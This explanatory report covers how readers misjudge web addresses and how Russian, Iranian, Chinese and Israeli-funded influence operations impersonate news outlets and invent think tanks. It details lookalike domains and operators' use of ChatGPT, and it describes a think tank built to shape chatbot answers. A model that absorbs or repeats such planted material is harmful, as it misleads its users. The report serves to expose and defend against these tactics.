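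A hidden owner is therefore no sign of deception, and a visible name proves little because a registrant can give a false one. Even when the owner is hidden, the record usually shows which company sold the domain name, when it was first registered, when it expires and which computers direct traffic to it. Investigators can use these details to link sites that the same people set up in the same week. For someone reading a single article, the date of first registration is the most useful detail.

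Suppose a fictional Institute for Strait Security says it has advised governments since 1994, but its domain name was registered in August 2026. The institute may have had an earlier address, or it may have made up its history. If it had an earlier address, it should be able to name it, and old reports should link to it. A recent registration date matters much less for a newsletter that says it started last month, because honest new publications also have new domain names.

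An old creation date is even weaker evidence, because domain names can be sold. A name usually keeps its original creation date when it is sold, so a site that opened this autumn can have a record from 2003. The Wayback Machine, a free service of the Internet Archive, can help because it stores dated copies of web pages going back to 1996. If it shows that straitsecurity.org belonged to a diving school until 2025, the institute did not publish there in the 1990s. A lack of old copies proves little, because the archive's software misses many small sites and some owners ask to be excluded.

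Public certificate logs can supply some of the missing information. Issuers record new certificates there, with their dates and the site names they cover. A log can show that a site was being set up weeks before its first article appeared, or reveal subdomains that nobody has linked to.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

A web address that exactly matches a known outlet's is strong evidence that the outlet runs the site. Anyone can copy the Northgate Ledger's logo and layout, but an impostor would have to break into the newspaper's systems or steal the domain name to publish at northgateledger.com. An exact match has very high cue validity because impostors so rarely have one.

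An address that differs from an outlet's usual one can expose a copy. If a page has the Ledger's name and design but its address ends in northgateledger.co, either the newspaper owns a second domain name or someone else made the page. Real outlets commonly have second domain names. For example, the BBC uses both bbc.co.uk and bbc.com, and the New York Times also owns nyt.com. Readers can usually find out whether the page is real by going to the address they know and checking whether it links to the other one.

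When a publisher is unfamiliar, the reader has no known address to compare with the one on the page. The Institute for Strait Security owns straitsecurity.org, but the address would match the institute's name just as well if a foreign ministry were paying for everything. Using the words "institute" and "security" in an address costs only the registration fee. An impressive name is therefore almost no evidence of who backs the site, and the reader has to look for evidence elsewhere.

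Even a web address that matches exactly identifies only the publisher. The Nairobi freelancer's op-ed against the port deal could appear at the real address of a respected newspaper, and checking the address would not reveal the consultancy's client. Outsiders write much of the content on newspapers' opinion pages, and influence operations have placed articles on genuine news sites under invented names.

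Some outlets also host pages that their editors barely control. The Times of Israel keeps its many outside bloggers at blogs.timesofisrael.com, so a reader who notices the subdomain can tell their posts from the outlet's own articles. Other sites put contributors' posts or paid articles under a path such as /community or /sponsored, and some give no hint in the address. A university's domain name may cover both official research and students' personal pages. On services such as Substack, each newsletter usually has its own subdomain, which points to the writer, while the domain name identifies only the hosting company.

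Newspapers also republish articles from news agencies and partner sites. These articles appear at the newspaper's own address, but its staff may have done no more than approve the headline. Hackers sometimes publish on real sites too. In May 2017, they put false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's state news agency, so checking the address would not have revealed the hack.

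### How well people read addresses

Albakry and colleagues showed 1,929 people 23 web addresses and asked which website each would open. Twelve of the addresses combined a real organisation's name with a filler word. In six of these, the organisation's name was in the domain name, as in mobile.cnn.com, and participants got an average of 5.2 right. In the other six, the name was only a subdomain, as in cnn.mobile.com, and they got an average of 1.2 right. Only 8.3% of participants got all twelve right.

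The score of 5.2 out of six overstates how well participants could read web addresses. Someone who always picked the organisation she recognised would be right about all six addresses that led to it and wrong about all six that didn't, and about a third of participants did exactly this. Participants named the recognised organisation for about 87% of the addresses that led to it, but also, judging by their wrong answers, for between two-thirds and four-fifths of those that didn't. A participant's belief that a link led to CNN therefore had a validity of at most 1.3.

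Technical experience helped only slightly. The most experienced group was right about 25% of the addresses with the name in the subdomain, compared with 16% for the least experienced. An address with an @ sign, facebook.com@google.com, confused people even more. It leads to Google, because browsers treat what comes before the @ as a user name. Only 15% of participants answered Google, while 28% answered Facebook. Participants regularly took online surveys and probably knew the web better than most people, so the public might do worse.

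Reynolds and colleagues used a wider range of tricks with 94 Americans, who typed in the identity of each site and also got credit for calling a misleading address fake. They were right about 93% of ordinary addresses and 40% of misleading ones. The results depended heavily on the trick:

| Kind of misleading address | Share identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Misspelled name | 70% |
| Similar-looking letters from another alphabet | 53% |
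| Known name in the path | 40% |
| "Secure" added to a known name | 36% |
| Known address as a subdomain | 31% |
| Very long subdomain | 26% |

Each figure is based on only about 85 answers, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far larger. People seem fairly good at noticing a wrong name but bad at noticing a right name in the wrong place. They make the second mistake because they don't know which part of the address counts. Only 16% of participants usually gave the domain name when they had to identify a site. They correctly judged 48% of the addresses that used a known address as a subdomain, compared with 29% for participants who usually looked for an organisation's name. Knowing where to look helps, but even the better group was wrong about half the time.

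Participants had little idea how badly they were doing, and 91 of the 94 said they knew how to tell which website they were on. When asked how they decided whether a link was safe, 29% mentioned the encrypted connection. This was the most common answer, but encryption doesn't identify a publisher. People who misread addresses rarely find out, like the confident readers who misjudged AI prose.

A page that looks right makes the address even easier to overlook. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to the link-shortening service TinyURL. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and 13% correctly relied on the address. More people became suspicious when they were then asked whether they would log in. Among those who explained their answer, between 23% and 33%, depending on the version of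 the address bar, said the address looked odd. Someone reading an op-ed isn't about to enter a password, so she has less reason to check the address.

Changes to browsers have not solved the problem. Thompson and colleagues tried seven designs for the address bar, most of which made the domain name stand out, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in. Reynolds and colleagues gave some participants the help that browsers offer, such as showing the site's name in darker letters. Overall accuracy was 61% with the help and 56% without it.

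These experiments are from 2017 to 2020. Browsers have changed since then, but the structure of an address hasn't, so the same mistakes are probably still common. None of the experiments used articles about a war, although Albakry and colleagues included four news outlets among their twelve organisations.

### Whether seeing the publisher changes belief

Even readers who know the publisher may not use that knowledge when they judge a claim. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 24 real headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts. Some participants saw no publisher information, some saw the publisher's domain name in small grey text, and some saw both that text and a large banner with the publisher's logo. Seeing the publisher did not significantly change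 how well participants told true headlines from false ones, or which ones they said they would share. Another experiment, with 1,845 more people, compared the grey text with the banner and again found no difference.

This is probably because people could already infer from the headlines most of what they would have learned from the publisher's name. Dias and colleagues collected 600 headlines from 60 mainstream, highly partisan and fake news sites. One group of participants rated how believable the headlines were without seeing their sources, and another rated how much they trusted the sites. The more people trusted a site, the more believable its headlines tended to be, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.43 in two samples. If a headline already sounds absurd, learning that it comes from a disreputable site does little to change whether people believe it.

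In an experiment with 2,007 people, naming the publisher changed belief in a headline only when the publisher's reputation clashed with the headline's plausibility. Naming a distrusted site lowered belief in its plausible headlines, and naming a mainstream outlet raised belief in its implausible ones.

Believing a headline less because of its publisher was often a mistake. Dias and colleagues checked the 120 headlines from distrusted sites that participants had found believable. 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood, and the researchers could not determine whether the other 21 were true. But they had picked each site's most successful headlines from 2017 and 2018, so the proportion may be different for ordinary articles or for a site that exists to spread false reports about a war.

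Most of these headlines were about American politics, where people have strong expectations about what is likely. A report that an army has moved two divisions to a border is harder to judge by plausibility alone, so the publisher's name may matter more. The effect of mainstream names on implausible headlines also suggests that a copied news site would help an influence operation most with claims readers would otherwise doubt, since a respected newspaper's name adds little to a believable claim. Dias and colleagues used only real publishers, so they did not test this on copies.

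## Recognising a copied news site

Most people misread web addresses, and a mainstream outlet's name can make an implausible claim easier to believe. Russian operators have exploited both since 2022. Some of their fakes are copied news sites, which reproduce a real outlet's name and design at a lookalike domain, one registered to resemble the outlet's own. Others are invented newspapers whose web addresses match their names. Many recent fakes are videos or screenshots that carry a real outlet's logo and are posted directly to social media, so they have no site address to check.

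### The Doppelganger copies

Two German outlets, T-Online and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reported the first copied sites in August 2022. A month later, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) described the wider campaign and named it in *Doppelganger*. Its operators had bought more than 50 domain names between May and September to imitate 17 outlets, including Bild, the Guardian and the Italian news agency Ansa. The copied sites had published about 80 false stories, most in German. The stories portrayed Ukraine as corrupt and full of Nazis, or warned that sanctions on Russia would leave Germans short of gas, bread and beer. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive updated until 2026, adds Le Monde and Fox News to the imitated outlets. It also describes copies of government sites that announced invented measures, such as a tax to support Ukraine.

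These are some of the documented addresses:

| Copied body | Real address | Address of the copy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der Spiegel | spiegel.de | spiegel.ltd | The ending |
| Der Spiegel | spiegel.de | www-spiegel-de.spiegel.fun | The ending, with the real address imitated in a subdomain |
| Bild | bild.de | blld.live | One letter and the ending |
| The Guardian | theguardian.com | theguardian-com.com | A hyphen replaced the dot, and a second .com followed |
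| French foreign ministry | diplomatie.gouv.fr | diplomatie.gouv.fm | One letter of the ending |

The first row is the typical case. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) lists 48 domain names that the company ties to the campaign. It says about 60% imitate real outlets, but 33 of the 48 listed names do, which is 69%. Of those 33, 27 imitate German outlets, and 21 keep the outlet's name and change only the ending. In the experiment by Reynolds and colleagues, people caught misspelled names more often than any other trick, but these 21 addresses contain no misspelling.

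Hardly anyone would type spiegel.ltd by accident, so the operators had to bring readers there. Fake Facebook profiles, some with AI-generated faces, posted links in the comments under established pages. All the profiles in one group were called Odette and supposedly worked for Netflix. The operators also bought advertisements through "burner" pages, abandoning each page after one advertisement. In September 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, reported that they had spent about $105,000 on advertisements.

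Meta blocked the copied sites it knew about, so the links usually went to an unrelated address that forwarded the reader to the copy. By August 2024 Meta had published more than 6,000 technical traces of the campaign, and 96% of them were forwarding addresses. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) documents the same method on X between December 2024 and February 2025. It also describes posts that needed no link because they put the message in captioned images or a video.

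The forwarding system also filtered visitors by country. An article meant for Germans opened only for visitors in Germany, and people elsewhere saw "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. So if a reader in Munich sent the link to a fact-checker in Paris, the fact-checker would not have seen the article.

### Who ran the copies

Alaphilippe and colleagues linked the sites partly through traces of Keitaro, an Estonian program for steering web visitors, which they found in several copies. The stories were connected too. In July 2022 a copy of the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine ran a poll asking readers which country they would like to live in. Days later, a copy of Bild announced that 68% of Ukrainians had chosen Russia, and a copy of Der Spiegel carried a similar story. The results of the Bild copy's own polls were in the page's code before anybody voted, and they added up to 95%.

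Evidence like this can show that one group ran many sites without identifying the group. Some clues pointed to Russia, as the operators had bought some domain names through a Russian seller and made videos on computers with Russian settings. Alaphilippe and colleagues still declined to name a culprit and said they couldn't rule out somebody posing as Russians. In December 2022, Meta named two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency, as responsible. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, confirmed this in June 2023.

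*Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) offers better evidence, from hacked correspondence between the Social Design Agency and the Russian Presidential Administration, which set up the team in 2022 and oversees hundreds of people. The agency kept a folder for the Administration on the Doppelganger group's work, with reposts of a false story about yachts bought for Volodymyr Zelensky and articles debunking it.

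That folder makes it harder to tell the operations apart. The English version of the yacht story appeared on DC Weekly, a site founded by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. His sites have spread stories for a different operation, Storm-1516. Perhaps the Doppelganger team wrote the story, as Lyndell concludes, but an agency that reports to its funder also has a reason to claim other people's successes. EU DisinfoLab cautions that there is no verifiable evidence that all these operations are centrally coordinated.

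### Why seizures and sanctions didn't end it

The European Union sanctioned both companies in July 2023, followed by the United States in March 2024 and Britain that October. In July 2025 the United States also sanctioned Aeza, which had hosted the campaign's sites. The sanctions freeze assets, and the EU's also bar individuals from travelling there. They don't cancel domain names, and they have less effect on someone who lives and banks in Russia.

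Recovering a domain name is slow. In October 2023, the French government got back the address that imitated its foreign ministry, after a ruling from the World Intellectual Property Organization. The ruling covered only one address, and Alaphilippe and colleagues counted 1,589 domain endings on the market in 2022. The Record reports that Meta thinks the existing remedies for domain impersonation "are not sufficient to have material impact at scale".

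American authorities seized a batch of the campaign's domains in September 2024. DomainTools dates the two big waves of registrations to mid-2022 and that same month. RRN, the campaign's pro-Russian "news" site, moved from rrn.media to rrn.so, and other sites also changed only the ending of their addresses. DomainTools treats this as very strong evidence of a single owner, but it also reports that rrn.world has belonged since 2026 to unknown people who use it to expose the operation.

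DomainTools concludes that the campaign matured under pressure, but its evidence shows more clearly that the campaign survived than that it grew. The last wave of registrations it found was in 2024, and according to other reporting, the copying of whole sites has slowed sharply since then. The people behind the campaign may have moved to fakes that need no website. The folder also suggests why exposure didn't discourage them. They could add an article debunking a fake to the folder as proof that somebody had noticed the fake.

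### Newspapers that never existed

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for an operation that typically plants a false article on a website and then spreads it through a network of X accounts. Many of its sites are invented local or national outlets. Recorded Future (2025), which calls the network CopyCop, found at least 200 new fictional media sites since March 2025, aimed at the United States, France and Canada. The network also used open-source language models, which operators can run on their own computers, so no AI company can see what they are doing or close their accounts, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian groups using ChatGPT.

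AI helps more with inventing a newspaper than with copying one. A copy of Der Spiegel needs only one convincing article, because its menus can link to the real site, whereas an invented paper has to publish hundreds of ordinary stories before it looks real. Propaganda sites used to need many writers for that, as The Star's *Hijacking news* (2025) points out, but a language model can now rewrite other people's news for next to nothing. For copies of real outlets, AI mainly improves the wording. EU DisinfoLab describes the early Doppelganger articles as often badly written, and OpenAI reported in May 2024 that the campaign was using generative AI.

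Checking the web address helps no more with an invented paper than it did with the fictional Institute for Strait Security. The reader has to find out what other people know about the paper.

Storm-1516 also copies real outlets. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) dates the start of this tactic to April 2025 and cites NewsGuard's finding that the operation had stolen nine brands, including the Sun and the investigative group Bellingcat. In November 2025 the operation set up PageSix.now, which resembled the New York Post's gossip section, to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse. According to NewsGuard, other sites posed as Der Spiegel, Politico and the fact-checker Correctiv to attack the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

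### A logo and no address

In January 2026 Euronews reported that somebody had cloned its reporters' voices for videos blaming a Ukrainian refugee for a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja już wybrała prezydenta Francji* (2026) describes a video supposedly from the French site Blast, in which two well-known journalists appear with the right voices, style and mannerisms. French authorities have found false documents and AI voices in a campaign against likely presidential candidates, according to The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026).

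AI can supply the voice, face or picture for these fakes. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. But people can also put a logo over stock footage without AI. Matryoshka, the most prolific Russian operation of this kind, posts around a dozen crude videos a day. Not every case is known to be the work of a state. Indicator, which investigates online deception, found that shallow imitations of CNN, Fox News and other media drew more than 200 million views with fake immigration arrests and AI-made clips about geopolitics.

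A clip in a Telegram channel has no domain name for a viewer to inspect or a government to seize. The viewer can only go to the outlet the clip appears to come from and look for the story there.

### How many fakes there are

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Its *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* announced in September 2026 that use of this tactic had risen by 850% in a year. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found 44 fake reports under real outlets' names in the first half of 2025 and 421 in the first half of 2026. NewsGuard later dropped the percentage from its headline because its searches in 2025 "were not as rigorous as they have been in 2026". Some of the rise therefore comes from better searching, and nobody knows how much. By then, outlets such as Boursorama, in *Euronews, Libération,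 AFP* (2026), had already reported a tenfold increase.

The total is more reliable. Between March 2023 and September 2026 NewsGuard counted 906 fakes that used the names of 163 outlets in 21 countries, and other groups had flagged most of the individual cases that Novaknown describes. Euronews was imitated most often, with 82 fakes, followed by Libération with 39. Eight of the 15 most imitated outlets were French, and Observador's *Fakenews. Aumentam reportagens falsas nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026) puts the number of fake reports about France's coming presidential election at 85. The total of 906 is probably too low. At a dozen videos a day, Matryoshka alone would have posted more than 2,000 in the first half of 2026, although some of them may not have carried a news brand.

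The published counts measure different things, so they can't be added together:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result | Interest in the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaphilippe and colleagues | Domain names copying outlets, May to September 2022 | More than 50 | Non-profit group that campaigns for tighter rules on domain names |
| DomainTools | Domain names tied to Doppelganger, 2022 to 2026 | 48 | Sells data on domain names |
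| Viginum | CopyCop sites, up to May 2025 | More than 290 | Agency of a government that the sites target |
| Recorded Future | New invented media sites, March to September 2025 | At least 200 | Sells intelligence on online threats |
| NewsGuard | Fake reports under real outlets' names | 906 | Sells monitoring of false claims about brands, and 25 of the fakes used its own name |

Each of these companies benefits if customers think the problem is large. Their counts are still worth considering, since DomainTools published its whole list and anyone can check it. But the incentive is a reason to prefer totals to growth rates, which depend on how hard a company looked each year.

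Attributions need similar care when they come from a party to the war. In July 2026 a fake edition of a Euronews programme claimed that $11 million had gone to Zelensky's parents. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, blamed Matryoshka. Euronews itself established that the video was fake, but the attribution to Matryoshka came from a government with an obvious interest in making it.

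NewsGuard has also counted false claims by Storm-1516 against France and Germany. It found 12 in 2024, 30 in 2025 and four in early 2026. NewsGuard links the increase to Europe replacing the United States as Ukraine's main backer.

### Iranian and Chinese networks

Most of the documented cases are Russian, which may partly reflect where European and American researchers have looked. But in 2019 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network it called Endless Mayfly and linked to Iran with moderate confidence. The network put false articles on lookalike domains of outlets such as Bloomberg and the Independent, including indepnedent.co. Once an article had spread, the operators deleted it and redirected its address to the real outlet, so anyone who checked the link after that saw a genuine site.

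The best-documented Chinese case used invented news outlets. In 2024 the Citizen Lab traced at least 123 sites posing as local news outlets in 30 countries to a public relations firm in Shenzhen. The sites mixed copied local news and commercial press releases with articles from Chinese state media. They also published attacks on Beijing's critics, but these articles disappeared after a while. Atlantico's *Propagande à l'IA* (2026) discusses a more recent network of fake outlets attributed to China, called Fawn Mianju.

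### Testing the signs of a copy

A reader who knew the real site's address could have recognised every copy in the first table by its address. She had to check after the page opened, because the link in the Facebook post showed only a forwarding address. Deleting everything after the first slash to see whose site it was, a check many careful people use, would have misled her. If she had done this while reading a false story at bild.eu.com, she would have seen the real Bild's front page, because the operators had set the bare address to forward visitors there. She could have detected the switch by noticing that the address bar now said bild.de.

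Other copies are harder to recognise. Viginum found a false Le Monde page at lemonde.com.co. Colombia lets people register names under .com.co, much as Britain does under .co.uk, so "lemonde" is the registered name in that address. A reader has to know that Le Monde publishes at lemonde.fr to see that the address is wrong.

The links on the false Guardian page worked because they led to the real Guardian. The false NATO site also linked to the real one, which U.S. Cyber Command says was for credibility. Working links therefore don't help distinguish a copy from a genuine site. Where they lead is more informative. If every link on a page goes to theguardian.com but the page itself is on a different domain, the reader should ask why, though some real outlets use two domain names.

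Readers can check a suspected copy of a news site, or a suspected fake video or screenshot, by looking for the story on the real outlet's site. In April 2026 a story published under the name of the French magazine Le Point claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers evacuated to France had deserted and joined gangs. Le Point said it "never published such a report". The number was also far too high. NewsGuard says France has sent 6,400 soldiers for treatment, and France 24 reports that about 200 Ukrainians were transferred to French hospitals. A missing article isn't always proof of a fake, because outlets delete and retitle stories and broadcasters don't post every clip. But when a sensational story is a day old, both the outlet and its rivals should have published something about it.

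The publication date is a weaker sign because the operator can type any date, so it can expose a copy only if it contradicts something else. The operators registered their first lookalike domains in May 2022, so a 2021 date on a spiegel.ltd article would have been clearly false, but they had no reason to make that mistake. Dates are more useful for checking pictures. The false Euronews video about the fire in Crans-Montana used a photograph of a 2019 explosion in Poland, and a reverse image search might have revealed this.

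A real journalist's byline can give false reassurance. One of the fakes that Viginum documented carried the name of a Le Monde journalist, who responded, "I have absolutely nothing to do with this content." A reader who looked up the name would have found that the journalist did work at the paper. To catch the fake, the reader would have had to open the journalist's author page on lemonde.fr and notice that the article wasn't there.

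## Checking an unfamiliar institute or author

A reader who suspects that a news site is a copy can look for the story on the real outlet's site. She has no original to check an unfamiliar institute or freelance writer against, so she has to find out whether the institute does the research it publishes, whether the author exists, and who pays. Four cases came to light between August and October 2026, two of them Russian, one Iranian and one funded by the Israeli government. OpenAI exposed three because the operators had used ChatGPT, and the fourth surfaced through a filing required by American law. As far as the published accounts show, nobody discovered any of the four by noticing something odd in an article.

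### The International Burke Institute

In July 2026 the Burke Institute's website had research papers, a ranking of countries by "sovereignty" and a list of experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. At least three of those listed were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and none of them had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) reports that another listed author had known nothing about it and that the list included dead scholars. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

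OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a piece on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor that Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, had written for Cambridge University Press. The Burke site credited it to a professor at Nottingham. Another came from the Migration Policy Institute, and the site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, next to her actual photograph. OpenAI thinks the operators wanted the authority of genuine research while hiding where it came from. Carelessness may also explain some of the false credits, since someone with a similar name, Kate Hooper, co-wrote the migration article.

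The institute put its own message in the sovereignty index and the country reports based on it, which portrayed Russia favourably and attacked governments that opposed its war on Ukraine. One report described France as "opened like a safe with historical capital" and sold off in parts. The bias was sometimes subtler. A report on Donald Trump's visit to Beijing noted that the United States ranked first in the index, then accused him of giving away some of the country's autonomy. A reader who checked only whether Russia ranked first might have trusted the index.

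The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the institute. They gave it instructions in Russian and had it write posts, mostly in English, for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also told it to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. The institute's Substack account posted replies to real users that ChatGPT had written, usually with a request to follow the institute. The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. The summary above Brandt's article describes the operation as using ChatGPT "to build a credible-looking research institute", which goes further than OpenAI's account. Some of the site's articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. Germans nicknamed their former government the traffic-light coalition, and one article called it "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

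OpenAI began with the promotional posts and followed them to the institute. If the operators had written those posts themselves, the company might never have looked at the website. Meta then used information from OpenAI to disrupt related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

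The institute rejects the accusation. It told The Jerusalem Post that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". A library would explain why the site has so many copies, but not why Samad's article appeared under someone else's name or why the site listed experts who had never agreed to be listed. The institute also issued a heated response to Le Monde's coverage of the case, but the response was unsigned, and the website names no founder or leader.

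OpenAI has stronger evidence about who promoted the institute than about who owns it. It says the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia but names no Russian agency or firm. It also found traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it says it cannot determine how they relate to the operators. They could be knowing partners, or employees unaware of the Russian accounts. The operators may also have been promoting an institute that somebody else had set up.

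Few people saw the posts. Telegram channels connected to the operation had larger audiences, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some of them mentioned the institute, and only occasionally. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an operation has spread.

A sceptical reader could have found much of this. The domain name was registered only in February 2025, and accounts differ on whether the earliest articles date from that September or October. Of the 36 sampled articles, 34 were copies, so a reader who searched for sentences from any three of them would have been checking at least one copy.

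### The Hanover Institute for Public Policy

The Hanover Institute's reports had no bylines, so it did not borrow any scholars' names. According to Common Dreams, it began publishing on 6 August 2026. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports in nine days, totalling over 560,000 words, or about 4,500 per report. Their titles were questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?", which Midlane (2026) quotes in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*.

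The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026) is restrained in tone. It opens by observing that Israel's foreign ministry states two war aims "and names no third", and adds that nearly all the casualty counts were "published by a party to the events". That is a fair warning about war statistics in general, but it also applies to the report itself, because a firm working for the Israeli government published it.

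Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* mentions a small disclaimer at the bottom of the think tank's page. According to Calcalist, the disclaimer says that an agency called Piro distributes the material on behalf of Havas, a French advertising group, and the Israeli government's advertising agency. It also refers readers to the US Justice Department for more information.

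Piro had to file its material with the Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law that covers public relations work in the United States for foreign governments. The department's stamp on the Gaza report is dated 7 August, one day after publication. Politico found the campaign in these filings, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The law requires a "conspicuous" statement of who is behind such material, and it is debatable whether small print at the foot of a page qualifies.

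The filings, which are also the closest thing to an explanation from the people involved, describe the articles as material for AI systems to consume and process, Calcalist reports. The site's design fits that purpose. Gizmodo notes that it has an llms.txt file, which gives language models a simplified guide to a website's contents. Gizmodo also notes that Piro advertises a service for influencing what chatbots say about products. A specialist named Lee, quoted by Common Dreams, said that language models favour statistics and strong citations, and that the reports had both. Lee also called the site "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank, down to its red, white and blue colours.

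It is less clear whether AI wrote the reports. 404 Media believes it wrote most of them, but Gizmodo could not confirm this. The volume suggests AI was used, since one writer finishing 1,000 words a day would need more than two years of working days to produce as much. But the institute may have launched with a stock of finished reports. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is dated 25 June, six weeks before the site reportedly opened, with a note saying it was updated on 6 August. Either the work started well before the launch or someone backdated the report, which made the institute look older.

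The cost is also uncertain. Common Dreams says Piro has received $900,000 from the Israeli government, while Midlane describes a $100,000 campaign. Both could be right if the larger figure covers all of Piro's work and the smaller one only part of it. Visitor numbers would be a poor measure of the campaign's success because it apparently aimed to get chatbots to repeat the reports to people who would never see the website.

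### Operation Dark Clark

The other two cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The Russian case involved the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center had published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

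Operators in Russia posed as an invented manager called Mia Clark to hire the researchers, pay their salaries and tell them what to work on. OpenAI named the operation after her. The evidence available to OpenAI suggests that the staff did not know who they were working for. If a reader had phoned one of them to ask whether the centre was genuine, the researcher would probably have said yes, sincerely but wrongly.

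The centre studied migration, which had little to do with the operation's main target, Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Such a harmless subject may have been useful because it lets an institute build up local staff and contacts without attracting attention, although this is a guess about the operators' motives.

Their other work was far more aggressive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a hoax from May 2026. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. They said some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction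 from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work: translating, editing and, above all, writing reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. They also used it to produce some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models. A detector would therefore have correctly labelled most of the centre's articles human-written.

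Those internal reports showed OpenAI the operation from the inside, but they are unreliable. The operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Other investigators had linked that story to Politology, a network that grew out of the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI left open whether Politology ran Dark Clark or the operators were boasting about someone else's work, as the Social Design Agency may have done with the yacht story. The operators also asked ChatGPT repeatedly about Politology and Wagner, which would be odd for members of Politology, though they may have wanted to find out what the public had learned.

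This uncertainty affects how far up the chain of command a reader can trace the centre. Leaked documents published in February 2026 indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service has taken over Politology, so a firm link to Politology would point to the Russian state. Without one, the evidence supports attributing the centre only to "operators in Russia". *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the case provides information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

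OpenAI rated the Dark Clark operation as a whole in category five, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. The best-documented spread came from the school hoax, where reporters could see real events or photographs, and it is weak evidence of how many people read the centre's research.

### Operation Bogus Bylines

On 22 September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a tiny weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column warning that Americans would keep paying for the war with Iran after the fighting ended. The author was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer. The same name had appeared on Daily Kos, a liberal American site, and in Middle East Monitor, which is based in Britain.

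Operators in Iran invented Hoskins and six other authors. Brodsky (2026), in *Iran Didn’t Need to Buy an American Newspaper*, lists the others as Alice Johnson, Jenny Williams, Michael Harrison, Sophia Gonzalez, Ericka Feusier and Noah Lamington. All were supposedly freelancers from Western countries who followed foreign policy or human rights, and most supposedly lived in the United States. Several of the names are very common, which helps an impostor because a search for "Alice Johnson" turns up many real people without revealing that this one is fake.

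The operators worked as a freelance journalist ordinarily would. They instructed ChatGPT in Persian to revise long articles in English, adapt them to particular outlets' submission rules, and draft pitches to editors. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), they also opened accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X for the authors. Сизов (2026) reports in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* that OpenAI's image-checking tool identified the portrait beside the Star's column as made with OpenAI's own software.

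It is unclear how much of the wording came from ChatGPT. Сизов calls the articles AI-generated, while Antoniuk says the operators used ChatGPT to improve them. If the operators wrote the drafts, the articles mix human and AI writing, like the Lisbon officer's analysis of the blockade. A detector might well give her column and Hoskins's the same label.

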